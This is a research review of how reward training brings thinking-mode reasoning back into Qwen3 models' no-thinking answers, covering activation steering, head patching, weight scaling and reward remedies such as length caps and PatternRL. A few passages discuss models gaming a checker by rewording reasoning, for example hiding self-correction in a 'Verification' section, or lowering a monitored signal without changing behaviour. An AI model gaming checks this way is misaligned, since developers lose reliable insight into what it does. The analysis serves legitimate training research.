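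Some of the audit's control directions are more informative than others. Liu and Honavar built a reference direction from the clean solution that the model writes after its think block. Adding it at full strength to the original Qwen3-8B halved the length of the answers and left accuracy slightly lower, so not every large push has the effect of v. For counter-steering on the Qwen models, however, the reference and random directions are weak controls, because the dose matched the drift that training had caused along each direction, and there was almost none. The MiniCPM test is more convincing because the dose along the reference direction was about half the dose along v. Accuracy went from 43.6% to 45.1% with the reference direction, compared with 30.4% with v.

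Counter-steering does cause some damage. The share of answers stuck in repetition rose from 2.2% to 4.5% for the final GRPO checkpoint of Qwen3-8B, and from 4.8% to 28.2% for the OPSD checkpoint with the highest λ. When Liu and Honavar repeated their calculation using only answers that ended normally, 91% of the accuracy loss remained. Of the questions that triggered repetition under counter-steering, 84% had also triggered it in the original model, which suggests that counter-steering mostly brought back old faults.

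Another of their results concerns us more. Subtracting v from the *original* Qwen3-8B, which had no training drift to undo, also lowered its accuracy, from 17.8% to 11.1%. We estimate that the dose used on the trained model would lower the original's accuracy by about four points. If the trained model lost the same amount for reasons unrelated to its training, its λ would fall from 42% to about 28%. The two models look even more alike in relative terms, since the original would lose about 23% of its accuracy and the trained model lost 26%.

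Part of this loss comes from removing the little self-correction in the original model's no-thinking answers, since subtracting v removed more than half of the reasoning markers. Four points therefore probably overestimates the damage. Still, λ is less precise than its sampling error suggests and could well be smaller.

Patching has a different weakness, which is that combining part of one network's activations with the rest of another's may produce a state that neither would reach alone. Some large patching effects come from such states, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that assign rewards, flags patched activations that lie unusually far from those of normal runs. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Liu and Honavar report such a check. The patched answers do at least appear normal, since all of them finished within the limit and their length and self-correction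 fell between those of the trained and original models.

### What the remaining gain could be

For the final GRPO checkpoint of Qwen3-8B, 17.1 points of the accuracy gain, or 58%, survived counter-steering. Liu and Honavar warn against treating this remainder as new skill, since one direction may not capture every form of leakage. Zhu's results support the warning, because eight directions removed far more than one did.

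Some of the remaining accuracy gain may come from less repetition. GRPO nearly eliminated the repetition in MiniCPM's no-thinking answers, and counter-steering brought little of it back, raising the share of looping answers from 1.6% to 6.6%. A model that stops looping gets more answers right even if it has learned no new mathematics and does no additional thinking.

Training may also have made existing reasoning more efficient. In Zhu's experiment, steering the original model at half strength produced about as many reflection words per answer as the trained model (12.4), but only 29% accuracy, compared with the trained model's 43%. The trained model therefore got more out of a similar amount of visible self-correction. Rewarding only answers finished within about 8,000 tokens would encourage this efficiency, which is a real improvement for users.

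The part of the gain that counter-steering *removes* may not be old skill either. Suppose training taught the model a new way to check a geometric argument, which it uses only when it reasons at length. Removing the long reasoning would also remove the check, and the lost accuracy would be included in λ as leakage. The ratio measures how much of the gain depends on long reasoning, which can differ from how much came from skills the model already had.

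Comparing the trained models with the originals in thinking mode gives better evidence of where the gain comes from. In another experiment, Zhu's team multiplied the weight change from training by various factors, without training further. Accuracy in no-thinking mode rose to 72% at a factor of three and then fell, never exceeding the original model's 74% in thinking mode. Liu and Honavar added v to their best GRPO checkpoint of Qwen3-8B and reached 55.3%, just under the original's 55.7% with thinking on. If training had added much new skill, the trained model with its thinking fully restored should have scored above the original. The token limit may have held both back, because 18% of the answers at Zhu's best factor didn't finish.

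Average scores can still hide individual problems that only the trained model solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the disagreement among researchers about whether reward training ever lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steered models that had no reasoning training and closed much of the gap with their reasoning counterparts while altering only 5–12% of tokens in the best cases. The paper concludes that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and active by the end.

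*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers more direct evidence for new skill. It found that some problems a model had failed 256 times in a row before training became solvable during training. But 256 failures don't prove that the model had no chance of solving a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so training could have just raised a small chance to a larger one.

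For a model with a thinking mode, the comparison has to be stricter still, because the model may be able to solve problems with thinking that it fails without it. A developer who wants to claim that training added new skill should take the problems that the trained model solves in no-thinking mode and give them to the original model in thinking mode, with many attempts and a generous token limit. The problems that the original still can't solve are the candidates for new skill. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Liu and Honavar report this test, although it needs only ordinary sampling and no access to activations.

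## Finding where the network reads the no-thinking prompt and what training changes there

Steering and patching showed that much of the accuracy gain depends on thinking-like activations. They didn't show how four tokens at the end of a prompt suppress those activations in an untrained model, or which parts of the network respond differently after training. Zhu and colleagues looked for both answers in the attention heads and the learned weight change.

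### How the empty think block reaches the answer

Most of the computation in Qwen3's layers handles each token separately, and only the attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and the ones before it, then combines information from them in proportion to those weights. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B each have 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32), and Qwen3-1.7B has 448.

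The empty think block comes last in the prompt, so no later prompt token can pass on its content. Information about the block can enter the answer only through attention heads that attend to its tokens, except for the first answer token, which the model predicts from the vector of the block's last token.

In the original models, about 90% of heads give the block less than 1% of their attention, averaged over the answer, and only five to seven heads per model give it 10% or more. In Qwen3-8B, the highest share is 64%, in head 23 of layer 4 (L4H23), followed by 25% in L18H19.

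*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that many attention heads in Qwen3-4B attend to the block, but its measurements cover only the first generated token, which directly follows the block. Zhu's figures are averages over up to 2,048 tokens.

### Cutting the answer off from the block

A head can put weight on a token without affecting the result, so Zhu and colleagues used attention knockout. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced this method to find where facts about a subject reach a model's prediction. In the chosen heads, Zhu's team zeroed the attention from answer tokens to the block and rescaled the remaining weights. The original models then processed recorded no-thinking answers under the unchanged prompt, without generating new text.

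One measure of the effect is the activation shift α, which is 0 in the original no-thinking mode and 1 in thinking mode. The other is how far the intervention X moves the next-token probabilities towards those of thinking mode:

R_KL(X) = 1 − KL(p_T ‖ p_X) / KL(p_T ‖ p_N)

Here p_T, p_N and p_X are the probabilities in thinking mode, in no-thinking mode and under the intervention. The average leaves out the first token, which the knockout can't affect.

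| Change to the original model | α, 8B | R_KL, 8B | α, 4B | α, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block deleted from the prompt | 1.03 | 93% | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Attention to the block cut in all heads | 1.11 | 89% | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Cut in the 5% of heads that attend to it most | 0.78 | 72% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Cut in a random 5% of heads | 0.03 | 3% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Cut in the 1% of heads that attend to it most | 0.59 | 53% | 0.56 | 0.11 |

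In Qwen3-8B, 5% of heads is 58 and 1% is about a dozen. Zhu and colleagues chose the heads by their attention to the block, without looking at the effect of the knockout, so how they chose the heads can't explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.03.

The top row of the table shows the prompt with the block deleted. This prompt has no opening think tag either, yet the model processes the same text almost exactly as it does in thinking mode. Thinking therefore seems to be the default, which the block suppresses. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, found the same in generated answers. When they left out the think tags and started Qwen3-8B's answer with "Okay", the usual opening of its reasoning, the model scored 72.7% on AIME problems, compared with 71.6% in ordinary thinking mode.

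Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced which heads contribute to Qwen3-8B's output. They found none that were specific to thinking mode, and many more heads contributed when thinking was switched off. They think the extra heads compensate for the missing reasoning, but Zhu's results suggest that some may be suppressing it. Suppression would explain why disabling five to ten of these heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 36.6%. But this is a difference of two problems out of 30, and accuracy on AMC problems fell from 67.4% to 61.4%. Neither paper checks whether the two sets of heads overlap.

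### Replacing one head at a time

Zhu and colleagues then asked which heads are responsible for the change made by training. They ran the original model on a recorded answer in no-thinking mode and replaced one head's output with that of the same head in the trained model. The patching effect is the resulting α divided by the trained model's α. Because a head affects only what comes after it, they measured α three quarters of the way through the network and tested every head up to that point, 864 in the 8B model.

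| Model | Head | Patching effect | Attention to the block in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L18H19 | 44% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | L25H28 | 26% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | L20H5 | 17% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | L18H19 | 37% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | L20H5 | 17% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | L17H25 | 10% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | L19H13 | 54% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | L16H9 | 30% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | L20H15 | 24% | 5.3% |

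All nine heads are among the 5% in their model that attend most to the block. Three heads picked at random would include 0.1 such heads on average.

The largest of 864 measurements could be large by chance, so the team ranked the heads on 30 answers and measured the top ten again on the other 60. The leading effects were 44%, 37% and 56%, nearly the same as before, and the top five stayed in the same order.

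The percentages can't be added up. Over all the patched heads, the effects sum to 2.5 times the full shift at 8B and to −0.4 times at 1.7B, where one head has an effect of −35%. Double counting probably explains part of this. In the trained model, L20H5 already receives the changed output of L18H19, so patching L20H5 can bring in some of the same shift again.

Heads L18H19 and L20H5 rank highest in both the 8B and the 4B model. With so many candidate heads, this match is very unlikely to be chance, so the two models may share some training history. In that case, the 4B result would not be a fully independent confirmation of the 8B result.

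Patching also doesn't show what happened inside these heads. Training may have lowered their attention to the block, changed what they pass on from it, or changed the input they receive from earlier layers. The published attention shares come only from the original models. Repeating the knockout on the trained model would help, because cutting off the block should have less effect if training has weakened its influence. Both head experiments used recorded text, so they measure the model's internal state and predictions but not its accuracy.

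### Where in the network the shift arises

In Qwen3-8B, the shift along the think direction is zero in the first ten layers and appears at layers 12 to 14. To trace its origin, Zhu and colleagues split the change in each module's output into two parts:

change = (W₀x′ − W₀x) + ΔWx′

W₀ is the original weights, ΔW is the change made by training, and x and x′ are the module's inputs in the original and trained models. More than 99% of the shift comes from the part in brackets, where the original weights act on a changed input. When the team removed everything in ΔW that writes directly into the think subspace, accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 43.1% with the full update.

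The parts of the update that determine what heads attend to and what each layer computes internally matter more than the parts that write a layer's results back into the token vectors. On their own, the former gave 34.3% accuracy and the latter 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for the original model.

Zhu and colleagues warn against concluding that training only redirected existing mechanisms. Any small update to a large network, even one that teaches it something new, acts mostly through the old weights.

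### Multiplying the weight change

Scaling up the weight update gives better evidence of where it leads. Zhu and colleagues took the change in Qwen3-8B's weights, ΔW, after 15 and 67 training steps and tested the models W₀ + cΔW in no-thinking mode for several factors c.

| Training steps | Factor c | Accuracy | Tokens | Finished | Answers with a closing think tag | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
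| 15 | 1 | 19.4% | 3,500 | 100% | 0% | 0.13 |
| 15 | 5 | 65.6% | 12,800 | 91% | 9% | 0.75 |
| 15 | 7 | 68.3% | 18,900 | 68% | 19% | 0.96 |
| 67 | 1 | 42.8% | 7,700 | 100% | 0% | 0.55 |
| 67 | 2 | 69.4% | 14,200 | 90% | 19% | 0.98 |
| 67 | 3 | 72.2% | 19,200 | 82% | 51% | 1.25 |
| 67 | 4 | 61.1% | 24,700 | 59% | 54% | 1.42 |

Under the no-thinking prompt, 443 answers from the scaled models contain a closing think tag, even though the prompt has already closed the think block and the reward didn't depend on the tag. Each of these answers contains the closing tag exactly once and has no opening tag. The original model never wrote a closing tag in 1,260 no-thinking answers. In the scaled models' answers, the tag's median position is 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in thinking mode. The text after it most often begins with the same words as a final answer in thinking mode.

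We would not expect a newly learned style of long reasoning to end with this tag. In Adhinarta's self-distillation runs, the stray tags could have come from a teacher in thinking mode, but Zhu's runs had no teacher. The tag is therefore good evidence that the update moves the model towards its old thinking mode. However, the tag doesn't appear in the unscaled checkpoints, and the larger scaling factors take the model far outside anything it reached in training.

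Accuracy peaks at 72%, just under thinking mode's 74%. But Zhu and colleagues chose the factors on the same 90 problems they used for testing, which tends to inflate the best score.

The 15-step update is more surprising, because accuracy had barely changed by then, yet multiplying the update by seven raised accuracy to 68%. Training had found the direction of thinking mode well before accuracy rose. Between steps 15 and 67, the size of the weight change only about doubled (from 0.51 to 0.97) while α quadrupled, which is consistent with noise cancelling out and the push towards thinking accumulating.

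*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for a wider pattern. It reports that across 13 training set-ups, most weights move in nearly straight lines during reward training, and that extending those lines produces models about as accurate as those from continued training.

### A learned response to a few tokens

Qwen3 learned its no-thinking mode from examples, and small changes to the prompt can disrupt it even without further training. When Yang and colleagues added "Okay" after the empty thinking block, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 21.3% to 55.3%. Adding "We" did not have this effect, and the model still wrote about 1,100 tokens on MATH500, close to its usual no-thinking length. But "We" did work on DASD-4B-Thinking, whose training examples of reasoning begin with "We need". Which words trigger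 reasoning evidently depends on the training data, not the architecture.

A small weight update can also bring long reasoning back under the no-thinking prompt. In Yang's experiments, even GRPO in *thinking* mode lengthened Qwen3-8B's no-thinking answers to AIME problems from 4,520 to 7,624 tokens and raised the total count of "wait" from 447 to 9,423, with no gain in accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, the count rose only from 542 to 917. Developers who train only the thinking mode should therefore still test the no-thinking mode afterwards.

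### What to monitor during training

Someone with access to the weights can detect the drift before accuracy changes, most practically by measuring α. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the same procedure for other traits, fixing the directions once and measuring every checkpoint against them. α must be measured at a layer after the point where the shift appears. In Qwen3-8B, it is close to zero at layer 9 even when the middle layers have shifted a lot.

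Estimating a direction takes little data. Liu and Honavar got almost the same direction from one response per problem as from 16 (cosine similarity 0.998). They also found that the accuracy lost under counter-steering grows roughly in proportion to the drift. In Qwen3-8B, the loss grows by about 17 points for each full distance between the modes. At that rate, a drift of half the distance means about eight points of accuracy on competition mathematics depend on recovered thinking.

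*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, recommends measuring activation drift at every checkpoint and comparing the model's outputs with the original's every 25 to 50 steps. Zhu's main 8B checkpoint came after only 67 steps, so a run like that needs more frequent checks. The guide also suggests inspecting attention at selected checkpoints, but calls it a "causal clue, not proof". The heads to inspect here are the ones that attend most to the empty block in the original model.

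Stray closing tags are easy to count, but a count of zero doesn't rule out a return of long reasoning, since Zhu's trained model never produced one. A better early warning would be to multiply an early checkpoint's update by about five and sample some answers. At step 15 of Zhu's run, this would have produced answers of nearly 13,000 tokens with about 45 reflection words each.

### Models other than Qwen3

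The head experiments cover three sizes of Qwen3 and only mathematics. Liu and Honavar also found drift towards thinking in MiniCPM4.1-8B but didn't test individual heads. Yang and colleagues tried their prompts on Llama and Phi models but didn't train those models in no-thinking mode.

Newer architectures may need a different test. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model in which only one layer in four uses attention. The other layers compress everything the model has read into a fixed-size state. The empty block could influence the answer through that state, without any attention head. These layers have no attention weights, as *TokenGate* (2026) notes for the related Qwen3.5, so an ordinary knockout has nothing to set to zero. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the method to Mamba, which also uses a fixed-size state, and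 a similar adaptation might work here.

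## Changing the reward to keep no-thinking answers short

In nearly all the runs described so far, a correct answer earned the same reward whether the model solved the problem directly or generated thousands of tokens reconsidering its work. A developer who controls the training can change that, with options ranging from lowering the length limit to running a second model on every answer. Each option lowers accuracy, adds computing time or reduces use of the no-thinking mode.

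Removing the bonus for skipping the think block doesn't keep no-thinking answers short, though it would be an even easier change. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5B AdaptThink model without the bonus (δ = 0). In Gan and colleagues' tests on five benchmarks, its no-thinking answers averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 2,281 for the model with the default bonus. It also used no-thinking mode less often, for 11.3% of its AIME24 answers instead of 44.2%. Even without a bonus, rewarding correctness favours longer reasoning wherever it helps.

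### One limit for every answer

The simplest remedy is to cap the length of no-thinking answers. Training software already has a maximum response length, and an answer that reaches it before giving a result earns no reward. Lowering the maximum takes no extra computation.

A loose limit has little effect. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO on the 1.5B model in thinking mode with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Answers on MATH500 shrank from about 4,900 tokens to 3,500, because the longest ones earned no reward, and then slowly grew again. In the 8B run by Zhu and colleagues, the limit of about 8,000 tokens was three times the untrained model's average answer length on AIME, so the model could return to long reasoning without reaching the limit.

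Tighter token limits do shorten answers. Gan and colleagues tested models from ThinkPrune, a method that trains a thinking model under a token limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the 1.5B model's average answer fell from 12,736 tokens to 6,039, and accuracy barely changed (37.0% to 36.7%). Lowering the limit to 2,000 in steps reduced the average to 4,625 tokens and accuracy to 35.6%. These models still think before every answer, so the limit does not create a separate no-thinking mode.

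A single length cap is hard to set for a no-thinking mode because reasoning on an easy question can be shorter than a direct solution to a hard one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the untrained 1.5B model averaged 978 tokens on GSM8K with thinking and 280 without. On AIME 2024 it averaged 2,190 tokens without thinking. A cap of 1,000 tokens would therefore cut off many direct answers to AIME problems while letting through a typical chain of thought on GSM8K. A cap of 2,500 would suit AIME better but would allow GSM8K answers nearly nine times their usual direct length.

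Gan and colleagues blame the reflection words in AdaptThink's no-thinking answers on using the same cap for thinking and no-thinking answers. The AdaptThink paper reports no separate cap for no-thinking answers, so its results may not test whether one would help.

### A limit for each question

Thinking-Based Non-Thinking (TNT), the method Gan and colleagues propose, gives each question its own cap. In a thinking-mode answer, the solution after the think block normally contains no second thoughts, so its length indicates how long a direct answer to the same question should be. The cap for question x is:

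L_x = ω · (1/|M_x|) Σ h(y), summed over the answers y in M_x

M_x is the set of thinking-mode answers in the group, and h(y) is the number of tokens after the closing think tag. The factor ω is 2, so that an answer slightly longer than average doesn't count as reasoning. If the group contains no thinking-mode answers, the cap is 1,000 tokens.

The rewards are AutoThink's basic ones, with a penalty for exceeding the cap:

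| Answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | 1 | 0 |
| No-thinking mode, within the cap | 2 | −1 |
| No-thinking mode, over the cap | −2 | −2 |

Suppose a group has three thinking-mode answers, two correct and one wrong, with solutions of 400, 500 and 600 tokens. The average is 500, so the cap is 1,000. The group also has two correct no-thinking answers, one of 900 tokens and one of 4,000. The short one earns 2 and the long one −2, which is less than a wrong answer of acceptable length would earn. We calculated the GRPO advantages with and without the cap:

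| Answer | Advantage without a cap | Advantage with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, correct (each of two) | −0.24 | +0.40 |
| Thinking, wrong | −1.43 | −0.26 |
| No-thinking, correct, 900 tokens | +0.96 | +1.06 |
| No-thinking, correct, 4,000 tokens | +0.96 | −1.58 |

Without a cap, training reinforces the 4,000-token answer as strongly as the 900-token one and discourages correct answers that use open thinking. The cap makes open thinking the better choice for questions that need long reasoning.

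The next table compares the resulting 1.5B model with earlier ones. Accuracy and total length are averages over AIME24, AIME25, Minerva, AMC23 and Olympiad.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens, all answers | Tokens, no-thinking answers on AMC23 | Share of no-thinking answers on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking | 37.0% | 12,736 | – | 0% |
| Thinkless | 36.1% | 8,373 | 367 | 5.0% |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 36.1% | 5,104 | 1,499 | 71.8% |
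| AutoThink, Stage 3 | 40.0% | 6,352 | 2,107 | 47.6% |
| TNT | 41.0% | 5,893 | 859 | 29.4% |

TNT has the highest accuracy of the five, and words such as "Wait" appear in fewer than 10% of its no-thinking answers on every benchmark. Total length fell by 53.7%, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 46.2%, which is close to the share of tokens that remained.

On AIME24, TNT's no-thinking answers averaged 995 tokens, but the model answered without thinking only 1.7% of the time. With 30 problems, that would be about eight answers even if the model attempted each problem 16 times. The average is therefore weak evidence of how TNT would handle hard problems if it had to answer them without thinking.

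The reward itself discourages direct answers. By our earlier estimate for MATH500, a direct answer earns 1.02 on average and open thinking earns 0.81, but every answer over the cap earns −2. If about 7% of direct answers exceed the cap and the rest are as accurate as before, open thinking earns more on average. On AIME, direct answers earn less than open thinking even if none exceed the cap.

Most of the token savings came from shorter thinking, which the cap doesn't limit. TNT's thinking-mode answers averaged 6,736 tokens, about half the untrained model's length, even though they probably answered the harder questions. The general training limit of 16,000 tokens may explain much of the shortening, since the untrained model averaged 16,865 tokens on AIME24 and answers cut off by the limit received no reward.

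Larger models can use the no-thinking mode more often. The 7B model trained with TNT skipped thinking on 14.3% of AIME24 answers and 58.3% of Minerva answers. Its accuracy across the five benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.2%, and its answers shrank from 9,833 tokens to 4,760. Results were less favourable outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the 1.5B model used about half as many tokens as before training but lost one point of accuracy.

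### What the ablation tests

When Gan and colleagues tested TNT's rewards without the cap, reflection words spread to 94.2% of no-thinking answers. With the cap, the share was 0% after 100 steps, 7.2% after 300 and 5.1% after 500. In this setting, the cap and its penalty clearly limit the spread of reflection words.

TNT's ablation compares a separate cap for each question with no cap. The claim that per-question caps beat a uniform cap depends on the comparison with AdaptThink, which also differs in its bonus and in how it samples answers. A run with TNT's rewards and a uniform cap would test this claim directly.

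The assumption behind the cap also holds better for the 7B model than for the 1.5B model. Zhang and colleagues measured the solution parts of the original models' thinking-mode answers, on the questions that AdaptThink later answered without thinking. At 7B, these solutions averaged 321 tokens, close to the 341 of the original model's no-thinking answers, and only 0.7% contained a word such as "Wait". At 1.5B, they averaged 1,799 tokens, compared with 665 for no-thinking answers, and 9.5% contained such a word. Doubling 1,799 gives a cap of about 3,600 tokens, more than five times the average length of a no-thinking answer. Before using TNT, a developer should therefore compare the lengths of their model's thinking-mode solutions and no-thinking answers.

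### Teaching both formats before the reward training

Thinkless relies on supervised training with paired long and short answers before reinforcement learning, rather than on a cap. Its short answers stayed short, and it had the lowest share of reflection words among the models Gan and colleagues compared.

The supervised data takes a lot of compute to produce. Gan and colleagues report that the supervised stage used about two million examples, 50 times as many as the reinforcement learning that followed. DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, had to generate answers for the set. Accuracy on AIME24 also dropped from 28.6% for the untrained model to around 10% after this stage, and the later reinforcement learning only brought it back to 28.4%.

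Thinkless also rarely used its short format, which limits what we can conclude from its results. With few short answers during training, the reward would have few chances to reinforce long reasoning in them. The model could also think openly on any difficult question, so it had little need to reason in the short format.

A supervised stage alone doesn't prevent reversion to long reasoning when the prompt fixes the mode. Qwen3 had already learned both formats before the reward training that brought long reasoning back. Because the prompt fixed the mode, Qwen3 could not switch to thinking mode during that training, so the only way it could use long reasoning to earn more reward was to write it in the no-thinking answer.

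### Penalizing reflection words or patterns

An answer can stay under a length cap and still contain second-guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest addressing this more directly by giving zero reward to no-thinking answers that contain implicit thinking, which they detect with a word list.

Such a list is easy to add to a reward, but a model can correct itself without using any listed word, so training may change the wording without removing the reasoning. The number of these words is also only loosely related to accuracy. Liu and Honavar found that steering produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reasoning markers per point of accuracy gained as training did, so the same improvement can come with quite different numbers of these words.

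A judge model can evaluate the whole answer instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Correctness* with Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which process images as well as text. They used GRPO to train the versions that answer without thinking, once with a reward for correctness alone and once with added penalties. They call the method with penalties PatternRL. The thinking mode was never available during training, so this is the closest of these experiments to training under a fixed no-thinking prompt.

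In PatternRL, a separate model checks answers for four faults. The first is leaked reasoning, meaning self-correction, drafts or narration of the thought process. The others are repetition, contradiction and analysis that doesn't support the conclusion. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, minus 0.05 each for leaked reasoning and repetition and 0.02 each for the other two faults, with the total deduction capped at 0.1. Wrong answers get 0 regardless of style. To save computation, the model checks only a random 60% of answers.

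The team built the checker by fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 57,578 examples. Three other models had labelled 90,000 responses, and the team kept those on which all three agreed. A developer who copies the method would need to do this labelling and training, and have the computing power to run the checker throughout reinforcement learning.

The two fault columns and the first accuracy column below come from 2,415 questions chosen to provoke these faults, so the fault rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

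| Model and training | Leaked reasoning | Repetition | Accuracy | Accuracy on ten other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 25.8% | 33.0% | 45.7% | 75.8% |
| 4B, correctness only | 33.8% | 43.8% | 48.1% | 77.9% |
| 4B, PatternRL | 24.5% | 18.8% | 47.3% | 76.0% |
| 8B, untrained | 23.4% | 25.3% | 49.4% | 76.7% |
| 8B, correctness only | 31.5% | 36.3% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| 8B, PatternRL | 17.2% | 15.2% | 50.7% | 78.9% |

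Training for correctness alone increased leaked reasoning by eight points in both models, so the effect isn't limited to text-only mathematics. With the penalties, leakage ended slightly below its starting level in the 4B model and clearly below it in the 8B model, but remained well above the thinking-mode rates of 10.0% and 6.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the remaining faults come from earlier training data and that a small penalty at this stage can't fully correct them.

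The penalties took away more of the smaller model's improvement. On the ten other benchmarks, correctness training improved the 4B model by 2.1 points, and the penalties removed nearly all of that gain. The 8B model lost about a quarter of its 2.9-point gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that a smaller model more often needs to explore and correct itself in its answer to reach the right result. Each configuration has only one reported training run, so part of the difference could be chance.

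### Why a small penalty can have a large effect

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so a deduction of 0.05 can have a large effect even though it is small next to a reward of 1. PatternRL samples eight answers per question. If all eight are correct and the checker flags one for leaked reasoning, the standard formula gives that answer an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35. Seven correct answers and one wrong one would produce the same advantages. Under a correctness-only reward, a group of eight correct answers has no effect on training.

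The penalty has much less influence on harder questions. If four of the eight answers are correct and the checker flags one of those four, its advantage is +0.86, compared with +0.96 for the other three, so training still reinforces it almost as strongly. The penalty therefore discourages visible reasoning mainly on questions the model already solves reliably, which may help to explain why some leakage remains. A larger penalty would affect hard questions more, but it would probably also lower accuracy more.

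### Did the reasoning go away or change its form?

The 4B model's results suggest that the penalties removed some useful reasoning. If they had only changed the wording, accuracy on the ten benchmarks should have stayed near 77.9%. The 8B model kept most of its gain, which could mean it learned to solve problems more directly or kept reasoning in a form the checker accepts.

The judge that measured the faults had instructions to exempt a polished explanation under headings such as "Analysis" and "Step 1", provided that it had no first-person narration, self-correction or wavering. A model could therefore move its checking into a tidy "Verification" section. The judge would count that section as repetition if it only repeated the conclusion, but would accept a useful second calculation.

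The judge used for testing was a different model from the checker used in training, so the improvement doesn't come only from exploiting the checker's mistakes. But that judge was also one of the three models that labelled the checker's training data, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

Measuring the activation shift α on fixed text would help distinguish the two explanations, because the result doesn't depend on the words the trained model writes. If reflection words become rare while α and answer length stay high, the model is probably still reasoning but using different words. The reward should not include α, because training could then lower α without reducing the reasoning.

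Length is a useful second check, but a poor substitute for reading the answers. Across 25 model configurations, Wang and colleagues found that longer answers had more faults. The judge flagged about 56% of the correct non-thinking answers in the longest sixth of answers. A simple length penalty would also have punished the 44% that the judge did not flag.

### Applying these remedies to a fixed no-thinking prompt

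A uniform cap works with a fixed prompt without modification. It suits a product whose questions are of similar difficulty, because one limit can then separate a full solution from long reasoning.

TNT's cap needs some changes if every prompt has an empty think block. The group would then contain no thinking-mode answers, so every question would get the 1,000-token fallback cap. Even before training, Qwen3-8B averages 2,700 tokens on AIME problems in no-thinking mode. If all five answers in a group exceeded the cap, all would earn −2 and the model would learn nothing from the question. If four were correct but too long and the fifth was short and wrong, the wrong answer would get an advantage of +1.79. Giving overlong answers the same reward as wrong ones avoids favoring the wrong answer.

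The developer can also calculate the caps in advance by running the original model in thinking mode on the training questions and recording the length of each solution. For the 17,000 questions in Zhu and colleagues' training set, three answers each would come to about 51,000 thinking-mode answers. Their 8B training run produced about 86,000 answers, but these were much shorter, so calculating the caps could take more computation than the training. Basing the caps on the original model's correct no-thinking answers takes less computation, although the hardest questions may have none.

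Under a fixed prompt, the model can't respond to the cap by thinking openly, so an effective cap should remove much of the accuracy that comes from longer reasoning. In Liu and Honavar's audit, 42% to 52% of the gain from GRPO depended on the drift towards thinking mode. A cap would probably remove roughly that share of the gain, and perhaps more if it also cuts off solutions that are long but direct.

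Penalties on patterns don't require thinking-mode answers either, and PatternRL has reduced leaked reasoning in models trained only to answer without thinking. These penalties suit a developer who can accept long solutions but not visible self-correction. A developer who wants to limit cost still needs a length cap in the reward, because PatternRL doesn't penalize an answer just for being long.

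## Separating the modes by training data, by parameters or by model

Length caps and penalties limit long reasoning during reinforcement learning. A developer can also try to separate the two modes further beforehand by choosing different training examples, giving each mode some weights of its own, or training two models. The published tests of better examples and separate weights stop after supervised fine-tuning, so the effect of later reinforcement learning on these two methods can only be inferred from the mechanism.

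### Choosing and ordering the examples

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on OpenR1-Math, a public collection of mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long reasoning in the thinking examples, and the no-thinking examples were ordinary worked solutions. "Mixed" training shuffles both kinds together. Two-phase training starts with thinking examples alone and then uses a mixture, the order Qwen3 used.

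The final recipe uses 140,000 examples and trains in two phases. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's average no-thinking answer on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 586, and the total count of reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Before this training, the model averaged 609 tokens and solved 75.0% of the problems. The next table separates the effects of the larger dataset and the two-phase training.

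| Training examples | Mixed, tokens | Mixed, accuracy | Two-phase, tokens | Two-phase, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,214 | 60.1% | 871 | 47.3% |
| 40,000 | 1,438 | 62.1% | 799 | 43.5% |
| 80,000 | 1,086 | 63.2% | 640 | 51.9% |
| 140,000 | 776 | 63.9% | 586 | 63.6% |

The reduction attributed to each change depends on which one we apply first. If we add data first, the larger dataset removes 310 of the 500 tokens and the second phase removes 190. If we add the second phase first, it removes 446 and the extra data only 54. But two-phase training on 80,000 examples also lowers accuracy by 11 points, and only the largest dataset restores it. Two-phase training seems to cause most of the shortening, while the extra data keeps the short answers correct.

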